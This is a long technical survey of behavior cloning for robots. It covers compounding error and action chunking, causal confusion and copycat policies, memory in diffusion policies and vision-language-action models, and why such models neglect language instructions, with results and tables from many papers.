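This simplified system is unstable, since a deviation grows even when nobody acts. The full proof uses two systems with at least two-dimensional states, both of which are stable when left alone. A coupling between two directions keeps one of them stable. In one part of the state space, all the demonstrations run along a single direction, and a policy that copies the demonstrator there cancels the coupling. The same dilemma then returns, because any smooth correction in the other direction makes deviations grow in at least one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in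 both, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. The first small deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the demonstrator's actions follow a complicated function that the policy can learn only approximately.

The recordings thus don't show which correction is right, much as they don't show whether the robot should go to the cup or to the spot beside the bowl. An engineer who knew $f$ could discard every policy that made the system unstable. More recordings of the same perfect runs would shrink the first deviation, but they wouldn't show which way to correct it.

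Policies that aren't smooth can sometimes avoid this growth in error. In the one-number system, a policy that alternates between $u=-1.1x$ and $u=1.1x$ removes the deviation within two steps, whichever sign is right. A policy that picks one of the two at random has an even chance of removing it at each step. This suggests that starting from random noise, as Diffusion Policy does, can help even when there is only one right way to do the task. But randomness only partly solves the problem. For a broad class of smooth but random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error while acting either grows exponentially or, as the data increase, falls more slowly than the error on demonstrations.

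If the system is unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on a hand, the factor can be $2^T$ for every training algorithm, even one whose policies are random, jerky or equipped with a memory of the whole run. The number of state dimensions the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

Changing the demonstrations does help. Suppose the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the states in the recordings are "well-spread", meaning that their probability density varies smoothly and few lie near the edge of the region they cover. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning while acting is then at most proportional to $T$ times its error on the demonstrations, plus a term for the states near the edge. This holds even if the system is unstable when left alone. Well-spread recordings include the demonstrator's responses to states on either side of the usual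 path, so recordings from two systems that need opposite corrections no longer look alike.

### How action chunks limit the growth

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of their difficult system. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it from 80 starting points for up to 32 steps. There is one direction in which the demonstrator never moves, so they measured how far each policy strayed in that direction. Plain cloning with a squared-error loss strayed far, and its error grew over the run. Diffusion Policy strayed less than plain cloning when it predicted one action at a time, and less still when it executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions.

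Random actions produced larger errors at first, but the system damped them, and in the end random actions did better than every trained policy. They would be useless for a real task, but this result shows that the growth in errors came from the policy's reactions and not from the system itself. As the plain cloning policy trained, its error on held-out data fell while its error when acting rose, which is another reason to distrust held-out error as a measure of performance.

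*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. While a robot carries out a chunk, the policy doesn't react to new observations, so it can't amplify its own errors, and a stable system damps them in the meantime. The paper proves that if the chunks are long enough, the error while acting is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, however long the run. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's steepness. The proof assumes that each chunk is what a stable policy would do in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

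Robot arms often meet the stability requirement, because a policy usually outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the joints toward them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) offers a theory of how the strength of the controller's pull affects the spread of prediction errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested policies on a simulated arm hanging up a tool, success rose sharply if the arm executed several actions before the next prediction. Predicting long chunks of actions but executing only the first action of each didn't bring the same gain. Executing chunks made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable when left alone.

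For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the demonstrator acts. The robot executes the demonstrator's action plus a random disturbance, but the recording keeps the action the demonstrator intended. The disturbance pushes the robot slightly off the path, and the next steps record how the demonstrator brings it back. With an equal mix of disturbed and ordinary demonstrations, the error while acting is at most proportional to $T$ times the error on the mixture.

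The training data includes ordinary demonstrations because disturbances shift the whole run somewhat, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would be less accurate on the normal path. In simulated running, this method performed about as well as DAgger without anyone having to watch the trained policy and correct it. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that such random disturbances may not suit robots doing very dexterous work.

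### What chunks do for policies trained on people

People pause during demonstrations. In a LIBERO task where the robot opens the bottom drawer of a cabinet, the operators stop for a moment once the gripper reaches the handle. The current image doesn't show how long the arm has been waiting, so a policy with only that input learns to start moving again with some probability at each step. An action chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows. The benefit of chunks on real robots may therefore have little to do with compounding error.

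Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) take up this example in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They compared chunks with "delayed" policies, which compute a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. If chunks worked by reducing the number of decisions, delayed policies should do badly. The table gives success rates in percent. Tool Hang is the task in which the simulated arm hangs up a tool.

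| Tasks | New action each step, current image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO, policies that acted on an old image did about as well as policies that output chunks of actions, or better. Lazzati and colleagues explain that errors have had less time to build up in an earlier image, so it looks more like the demonstrations. For a class of smooth systems, they show that errors can grow by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ steps in the worst case if the policy uses the current state. With either chunks of $k$ actions or a delay of $k$ steps, the bound is about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $T=100$ and $k=10$, these factors are roughly $10^{30}$ and $3\times10^{10}$. No real arm could produce errors that large, but because the same bound holds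 for chunks and delays, the older observation is enough to explain the improvement in the bound.

A fixed delay isn't always enough, as the results on Tool Hang show. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different earlier images, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that it therefore works like a group of predictors whose mistakes partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random at every step uses the whole group, and recovered most of the lost success. Results were similar on a real Franka arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. With 50 demonstrations per task and 50 attempts per policy, random delays did at least as well as chunks, while a fixed delay generally did worse. These policies ran at 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 or 60 steps a second, which includes the rate at which π0.7 runs, delayed policies no longer matched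 chunks.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of human habits from compounding error more directly in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They wrote a program that demonstrated a simulated furniture-assembly task using only information the policy could also observe. Policies trained on 200 or more of its demonstrations did best when they executed one action before predicting again, while policies trained on human demonstrations did best with about six. When the researchers added pauses, repeated alignment attempts and hidden plans to the program, executing several actions at a time again worked better than executing one.

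Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without pauses, the best policy executed four actions at a time. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time, and three rounds of human-guided corrections also had little effect on it. A longer memory, however, reduced the need to execute actions in chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, a policy that remembered 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with a two-frame memory.

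These results seem to conflict with the Tool Hang experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which chunks helped although the demonstrator was a deterministic program that never paused. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's group used too few demonstrations, or that keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that succeeded about 70% of the time made its behavior harder to predict. The first explanation fits their own result with 100 demonstrations. So compounding error is probably a large part of the problem with few demonstrations, and human pauses and hidden plans matter more with several hundred. However, the evidence for where that change happens comes from one simulated task.

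### Recoveries that nobody demonstrated

Robot foundation models train on far more than a few hundred demonstrations. A large and varied dataset covers more of the states a robot might drift into, so the theorem about well-spread data gives some reason to expect compounding error to shrink. One sign of this would be a robot that recovers from its mistakes even though nobody demonstrated the recovery.

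*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of entering a household-task contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge, describes such recoveries. After training on 22 tasks, the simulated robot backed away from a failed grasp, repositioned itself and tried again. It also changed its angle of approach after hitting a door frame. According to the account, no demonstration contained these retries. But the team's final score was 1.78%, so the recoveries didn't make the robot reliable.

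The winners of the 2025 contest had a similar experience with more data. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes demonstrations so clean that they contained no recoveries. A common failure was that the robot closed its gripper on empty air and got stuck, because almost nothing in the data showed a robot reopening its gripper after a miss. After training on 50 tasks, it did reopen the gripper by itself, but only rarely, and the success rate barely rose.

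A hand-written rule helped much more. If the gripper was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in training, the program opened it. On selected tasks where failed grasps were common, this rule alone roughly doubled the success rate. So the robot could often finish the task once something returned it to a familiar state, but training on 50 tasks hadn't taught it to return to one reliably.

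*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports how often policies on a low-cost real arm recovered from a failure without help. π0.5 recovered in 30.8% of cases and another VLA, Wall-X, in 20.5%. ACT, a smaller policy that also predicts chunks of actions, recovered in 6.5%, and SmolVLA in 3.2%. In a task that involved packing several objects, π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 cases, ACT in 0 of 17, and SmolVLA in 0 of 16.

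This is consistent with the idea that broad pretraining helps, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because the models differ in design as well as data. Each model also had to recover from its own failures, which may not have been equally hard to fix. Large datasets can also contain operators' mistakes and second attempts, so a model that recovers may be imitating what it was shown. Recoveries by models trained on the clean BEHAVIOR demonstrations are better evidence that recovery can appear without being demonstrated, but they were rare.

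The most optimistic report comes from a company describing its own model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* announcement gives success rates above 99% on several simple tasks, after about an hour of robot data for each result, and describes a broad range of recoveries in unexpected scenarios. Errors can seldom have grown out of control on those tasks, but the success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that rarely makes mistakes from one that corrects them well. Large and varied data seem to make compounding error less severe, though the failure rates on harder tasks show that it still occurs.

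### How drift can expose a wrong goal

Compounding error is itself a capability failure, but the resulting drift also changes the scene and can separate cues that appeared together in every demonstration.

In the kitchen example, the cup stands at 50 cm and the bowl at 30 cm. Suppose the arm drifts on its way in, clips the bowl and pushes it to 20 cm. This error creates a crossed test, because a policy that learned to go to the cup will still reach for 50 cm, while one that learned to go to the spot 20 cm to the right of the bowl will reach for 40 cm.

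A drifting robot can also reach a state that looks like a different moment in the task. The student's robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge sometimes tried to open a door that it was already walking through, and collided with it. It relied only on its current observation and had no memory of having opened the door. The robot reached its destination in about 30% of navigation attempts when it kept averaging new predictions, and in every attempt when it carried out 50 predicted actions at a time.

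A robot's own recent motion can mislead it in a similar way. In smooth demonstrations, the last movement predicts the next one very well, but a robot that has drifted off course will drift further if it continues its last movement.

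## Mistaking an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause

Causal confusion, or causal misidentification, is reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it, such as a robot's last movement, which predicts its next one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving cars that learn by behavioral cloning from the same drives. One network sees the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the car with the masked dashboard drives well, while the other brakes only when the brake light is already on.

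The model that is shown the dashboard brake light drives worse, even though it has more information. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The light is also easier to detect than the real reason to brake, which may be a pedestrian, because the light is always in the same place in the image and a pedestrian can appear anywhere.

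The driver's own actions switch on the brake light, whereas the bowl in the kitchen example stood beside the cup because somebody had put it there. Once the network drives, its actions control the light, so the light is no longer an informative cue.

### Causes, nuisance variables and interventions

Formally, an observation at time $t$ is a list of variables $X^t=[X_1^t,\dots,X_n^t]$, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the light, and $A^t$ is the expert's action. Some of the variables cause the action. The expert ignores the rest, which de Haan and colleagues call nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still correlate with the action because both depend on the previous state and action, $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, which makes $Z^t$ a confounder. For example, if the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is on now and the driver is probably still braking.

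Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time, in stretches that last 20 steps on average. When the light is on, the driver brakes at that step with probability 0.95. Now a mechanic rewires the light so that it comes on at random moments. The driver pays no attention to it and brakes in about 10% of the moments when it is on. In the notation of causal inference,

$$p(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})=0.95,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.10.$$

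De Haan and colleagues treat any distribution shift in the state as an intervention, meaning that the state is set from outside and no longer depends on whatever normally controls it. A policy that must work under such shifts therefore has to match $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$, the expert's response to a state set this way, where *do* marks the intervention. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets all these responses right must also have identified the right causes.

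Statistics on the recordings may not be enough to find the causes of the expert's action. A standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once $Z^t$, which includes the previous state and action, is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple control task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They added the previous action to the car's position and velocity as a nuisance variable. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Once $Z^t$ was known, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would conclude that none was a cause. It fails because the car's previous state and action already determine its current position, so the position adds no information.

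### Experiments with a visible previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested how much damage such a cue does by cloning experts on five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without an indication of the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the inputs included the previous action in one version and random noise in its place in the other. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small digit in a corner of the screen.

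All the policies had close to zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the sign approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, but those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower held-out error but still played worse.

These cues were artificial, but a record of the recent past can reveal the same information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from overhead images, with or without the car's recent path.

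| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far as the one without. The number of collisions varied widely, averaging 6.49 with a spread of 5.72. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the history the network used, so it is less direct evidence of causal confusion than the experiments that added a single known cue.

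### Searching for the right causes

The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues starts by training one network for every possible set of causes. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each variable that might be a cause. The policy is

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),$$

where $X\odot G$ sets every variable marked 0 to zero, and the network $f_\phi$ also receives $G$ itself. If the variables are the pedestrian, the traffic light and the dashboard light, then $G=(1,1,0)$ gives a policy that can't see the dashboard light. Training picks a new $G$ at random for each example, so a single network learns to act under all $2^n$ possibilities.

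The demonstrations alone aren't enough to determine which $G$ is right, so the researchers collect new evidence in the next stage. If an expert is available, they run a mixture of the candidate policies, pick out the states where the candidates disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. Otherwise they run one candidate at a time and record its return, the total reward for the episode. Either way, they fit one weight to each variable according to how well the candidates that use it perform, and try promising combinations more often. With the 30 variables they used for Pong, this means fitting only 30 weights instead of testing about a billion candidate sets.

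Searching by returns found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes. Searching by expert queries also found them, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar scores. Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for the score. Searching by returns did work there, and in Pong and UpNDown the policy it found scored as well as one that had never seen the digit.

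The method needs each input variable to stand for one thing, but the same pixel may show a pedestrian in one frame and a hedge in the next. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate features, which by itself lowered performance somewhat. They also tested mixed inputs by rotating the three numbers of MountainCar so that each became a blend of all three. With the mixed inputs, the score after 20 expert queries was −165 instead of −140, and the score after 30 episodes of searching by returns was −145 instead of −137.

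This remedy also needs more than a fixed set of recordings, because somebody has to answer queries or score the robot's attempts. De Haan and colleagues tested it only in these synthetic settings. Recording the demonstrator's gaze, or letting a teacher mark the objects that matter, can also supply information about causes.

### Copying the last action

In the Atari games, the researchers drew the previous action on the screen. A policy that sees several past frames can often infer the previous action from the frames alone, since two successive images show whether a car is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that many reported cases of causal confusion come from policies that recover the last action and repeat it. They call this the copycat problem.

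Suppose a driver switches between throttle and brake once every 20 steps. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the driver switches, so it is 95% accurate. A policy that bases its actions on the traffic but gets one step in ten wrong is 90% accurate, so the cloning loss would favor the first policy.

The copycat's 5% error falls entirely on the moments when the driver decided to change action. On held-out recordings, each of these mistakes lasts one step, because the next frames show what the driver did. When the copycat drives alone, the last action is its own, so it never moves off if it starts at a red light with the brake on, and it never brakes if it starts at cruising speed.

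Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robots. They hid the velocities, so a single frame didn't show how the robot was moving, and gave the cloned policies two frames. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. The capability failures included a walking robot that fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action and never bent, and some copies of a running robot that never started to move.

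Deleting all information about the last action would be a mistake, because the last action does help predict the next one. Wen and colleagues delete only the part that isn't also in the next action. An encoder turns the recent frames into a list of features $e_t$, from which a decoder predicts the action $a_t$. Meanwhile, a third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and it also receives the correct $a_t$. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary's predictions worse. The encoder gains nothing by discarding what $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ have in common, because the adversary already has $a_t$. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry in total. With the adversary $D$, the decoder $F$ and the encoder $E$, the objective is

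$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\big]+\lambda\,(\text{information in }e_t)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average of $e_t$ before the method adds noise, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties. The table gives the average score per episode. All the cloned policies learned only from recordings.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the adversarial method | Expert |
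|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Even without the adversary, a second frame helped in five of the six tasks, so copying reduced the benefit of history here but didn't eliminate it. In Hopper, using the adversary without the information penalty made the error on held-out actions about ten times larger but more than doubled the score. The 2019 search for causes scored lower than the adversarial method in all four tasks where it could run, even though it could try actions in the simulator. Wen and colleagues suggest that it failed to separate the inputs into meaningful variables. Their own method's improvement on image-based tasks wasn't yet significant, which is a serious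 limit for robots with cameras.

### Whether the problem is about causes at all

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that the copycat example involves no confounding in the technical sense, because nothing in it is hidden from the network. The supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is among the variables that de Haan and colleagues let the policy observe. If the policy can observe everything that influenced the expert, then $p(A\mid X)$ and $p(A\mid do(X))$ are the same.

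In the brake-light example, the gap between 0.95 and 0.10 appears when we look at the light alone. Once we also know whether a pedestrian is in the road, the driver is equally likely to brake whether the light came on normally or through the mechanic's rewiring. The recordings contain evidence of this, because the light and the action are mismatched at every switch. A flexible enough network trained by plain cloning would learn to ignore the light if it had unlimited data covering every combination of pedestrian and light.

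Spencer and colleagues therefore put the failure down to too little data or a network that can't represent the expert's policy. Some error is then unavoidable, and it collects where it does most harm, because the network leans on features that predict the action well but change once the network acts. They see this as distribution shift driven by feedback, and they distinguish degrees of difficulty by whether the network can represent the expert and which states the expert visited:

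- If the network can represent the expert's policy, enough demonstrations will solve the problem.
- If it can't, but the expert visits every state the robot will reach at least $1/C$ times as often as the robot does, the extra cost of cloning grows in proportion to $CTe$, up to the familiar bound of $eT^2$. Here $T$ is the number of steps and $e$ the error rate on demonstrations. With a simulator, an engineer can find out where the policy goes and give more weight to demonstrations from those states. This brings the cost down to about $Te$ with no further questions to the expert.
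- If it can't, and the expert never visits some of those states, errors can grow with $T^2$ unless the expert labels new states.

They also found that common benchmarks were too easy to reveal the problem. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 on the walking robot, against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on the running robot, against the expert's 4,487. These runs used the standard inputs, with no added sign of the last action. But Spencer and colleagues report that when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, better optimization and different networks gave reasonable results.

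Spencer and colleagues are right on the technical point about the 2019 experiments, where every relevant variable was visible. They accept the causal account when something that influenced the expert is missing from the inputs. This is common in robotics. An operator standing beside the robot may see the back of a shelf that is outside its cameras' view, and the network can't learn why the arm went there, however many recordings it trains on.

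When everything is visible, the two accounts largely describe the same failure but lead to different remedies. Thinking about causes helps engineers guess, before the robot runs, which inputs to distrust. Thinking about distribution shift gives them a reason to collect more data around the moments when the action changes. As with the cup and the bowl, more data helps only if it includes cases where the cue and the action don't occur together.

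### Long histories in diffusion policies

The copycat experiments used networks that give a single best guess for each action. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions starting from random noise, may have the opposite fault of depending too little on previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before and divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's. Single-guess policies scored above 1 on three simulated tasks. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, and their actions depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times less strongly than the expert's did.

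Torne and colleagues interpret this as too little use of past actions. The ratio alone can't prove that, because random variation between samples would also make actions harder to predict. But their remedy gives the interpretation some support. They trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which forces it to keep information about what it has done. The ratio rose to about the expert's level, and the success rate also rose. On four real tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history but no past-action prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks, while policies with both averaged 70%.

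The 2020 remedy removes information about the last action, and the 2025 remedy adds it. Both helped because they corrected different faults in different kinds of policy. An engineer who assumed that every policy with a history is a copycat could make a diffusion policy worse by removing that information.

Later researchers have questioned how much of the trouble comes from history itself. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different networks and amounts of data. One of the network designs that Torne's group had used did badly with long histories, while another often did well without a special remedy if it had enough demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the center of a table and later return it to where it started. When policies with long histories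 managed to push the block both ways, they usually returned it to the right side. Most of the failures of long-history policies came from handling the block badly, so they were capability failures rather than lapses of memory. Agarwal and colleagues say nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to Diffusion Policy.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a real two-armed robot on four tasks that need memory. Policies that saw only the current image succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average, and policies with a plain history in 12.8%. Predicting past actions raised this to 31.8%. In a task of moving two handfuls of marshmallows, the policy with a plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

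Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to demonstrations covering too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a robot that misses a grasp twice soon has a history that no demonstrator produced. In a simulated task of entering a seven-digit code, they trained the network to output how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. This count became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer action chunks made the memory more reliable but didn't close the gap.

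Their own method keeps only a few key frames from the history, such as the moment the marshmallows fall into the bowl. A vision-language model picks these frames, so a clumsy run and a clean one look alike to the policy. Average success rose to 53.6%. On a task of swapping mugs, plain history matched it once there were enough demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Agarwal's group found that freezing the image encoder after training it on short histories often helps, but Sobol Mark's group found that it hurts.

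### Robots that remember

Large and varied training data may make copying less of a problem for VLAs. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) added several seconds of video memory and a written summary of earlier events to Physical Intelligence's π0.6. On dexterous tasks that don't need memory, the new model did as well as the version without it, even though they took no special measure against copying. They credit the variety of the pretraining data, which includes different speeds, good and bad episodes, and internet video. When they introduced the video memory only during fine-tuning, the model used it noticeably less well. That comparison shows that pretraining with memory helps, but not that the variety of the data prevented copying.

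The written summary also caused a feedback problem. In demonstrations, an instruction such as "pick up bowl" usually occurs once. If a robot keeps missing the bowl and stores the instruction at each attempt, its memory fills with repetitions it never saw in training. A version that stored every instruction did much worse. The final model records a step only after it succeeds.

Giving a robot memory can also add cues that it mistakes for causes. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a version of π0.5 that stores 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, each with a time stamp. In one simulated task, the robot has to move a cube to a target up to five times and then press a button. Demonstrators work at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed moves correctly 89% of the time. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five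 seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 runs, nearly always because it pressed the button too early. When they kept the pauses out of its memory, success returned almost to its original level.

In another test, they changed only the time stamps. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, success fell to 18 of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot moved the cube too many times. This is an intervention in the sense of de Haan and colleagues, and it shows that the policy uses elapsed time as a cue. The robot moves the cube and presses the button skillfully, but its rule for when to stop is wrong.

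Removing the time stamps wasn't enough, because the frames from a pause still took up room in memory. A model trained without stamps succeeded in only 21 of 50 runs with pauses. Training on demonstrations with added pauses didn't remove the fault and made the robot worse at counting. Skipping any stretch after which the scene had returned to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining.

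Some policies use the right part of their memory. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a robot that has to remember which cover hides a red block. When the researchers masked the past frames that showed the block being covered, the robot chose the wrong cover, but masking irrelevant frames did not change its choice.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) show in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* that a robot can act differently when its history changes without using its memory correctly. In their task, a block starts on one of two trays, and the robot has to lift it and then return it to the same tray. They gave a trained policy two different histories that ended in exactly the same scene, with both trays empty, so the policy could tell only from memory where the block belonged. Swapping the history changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the policy reliably chose the correct tray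 for both histories in only 20 of the 64 pairs. It had completed all 20 of its ordinary trial runs, in which later steps could correct a bad first move. On a real two-armed robot, a retrained version returned the block correctly nine times and put it in the wrong place five times.

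## Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A VLA may also learn a scene shortcut if each scene came with only one task in training. It then does the task that usually went with the scene, regardless of the instruction. This would explain why the GR00T robot kept picking up the original object after the researchers asked for another one.

### How much an instruction can add to an image

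Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put a limit on what a policy can gain from its instructions. Write $H(\ell\mid o)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, that someone who sees only the image $o$ has about the instruction $\ell$. Seeing the demonstrator's action $a$ as well lowers this uncertainty to $H(\ell\mid a,o)$. The difference is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image already reveals:

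$$I(\ell;a\mid o)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid a,o)\le H(\ell\mid o).$$

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. Shared information is the same in both directions, so $I(\ell;a\mid o)$ also measures how much the instruction helps predict the action.

Suppose that in one kitchen the operators always picked up the ketchup. The image settles the instruction, $H(\ell\mid o)$ is 0 bits, and the instruction can add nothing. In a second kitchen they picked up the ketchup half the time and the milk half the time. The uncertainty there is

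$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1\text{ bit}.$$

If 1% of the scenes in a dataset are like the second kitchen and the rest are like the first, the average is $0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1=0.01$ bits. With a log loss, using the instruction can lower the average loss by at most this much, even though a policy that ignores it will choose the wrong task about half the time in the ambiguous kitchens.

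Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculated a similar quantity for the four main LIBERO suites, counting tasks instead of sentences, and got 0.880 bits. Nearly all of it comes from LIBERO-Goal, where ten equally likely tasks share one layout, which gives $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits. That suite holds a quarter of the tasks, so it contributes 0.83 bits. Counting tasks is better because rewording the same request in twenty ways raises $H(\ell\mid o)$ without making the instruction any more useful for predicting the action.

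The uncertainty also shrinks as a demonstration proceeds. Once the gripper is carrying the bowl toward the stove, the image shows which task is under way, so the instruction matters mainly in the early frames, even in an ambiguous scene.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why VLAs neglect language. A demonstration of $T$ frames has $T$ images and $T$ actions but only one instruction, so language varies far less than the rest of the data. This can't be the whole cause, because the ratio is just as lopsided in LIBERO-Goal, where policies do learn to use their instructions. What the image reveals about the task seems to matter more.

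The bound shows only that when the image determines the instruction, training on the recordings doesn't reward a model for depending on language. Lian and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the model can't learn to depend on it. But a VLA starts from a network that already connects words with objects, and it might keep using that connection, since training doesn't penalize doing so.

### Policies that never receive an instruction

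Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions to test how well a policy can perform from the image alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

They repeated the experiment on LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three policies trained as usual, removing the instruction only at test time. The table shows the success rates from both experiments, in percent.

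| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' VLA | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| | Absent in training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| | Absent in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| | Absent in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
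| π0 | Present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| | Absent in testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

The scores on LIBERO-Goal are close to what guessing would give. Hou and Zhao (2026) note in *LangGap* that if $k$ tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed in at most $1/k$ of them, which is 10% for LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks.

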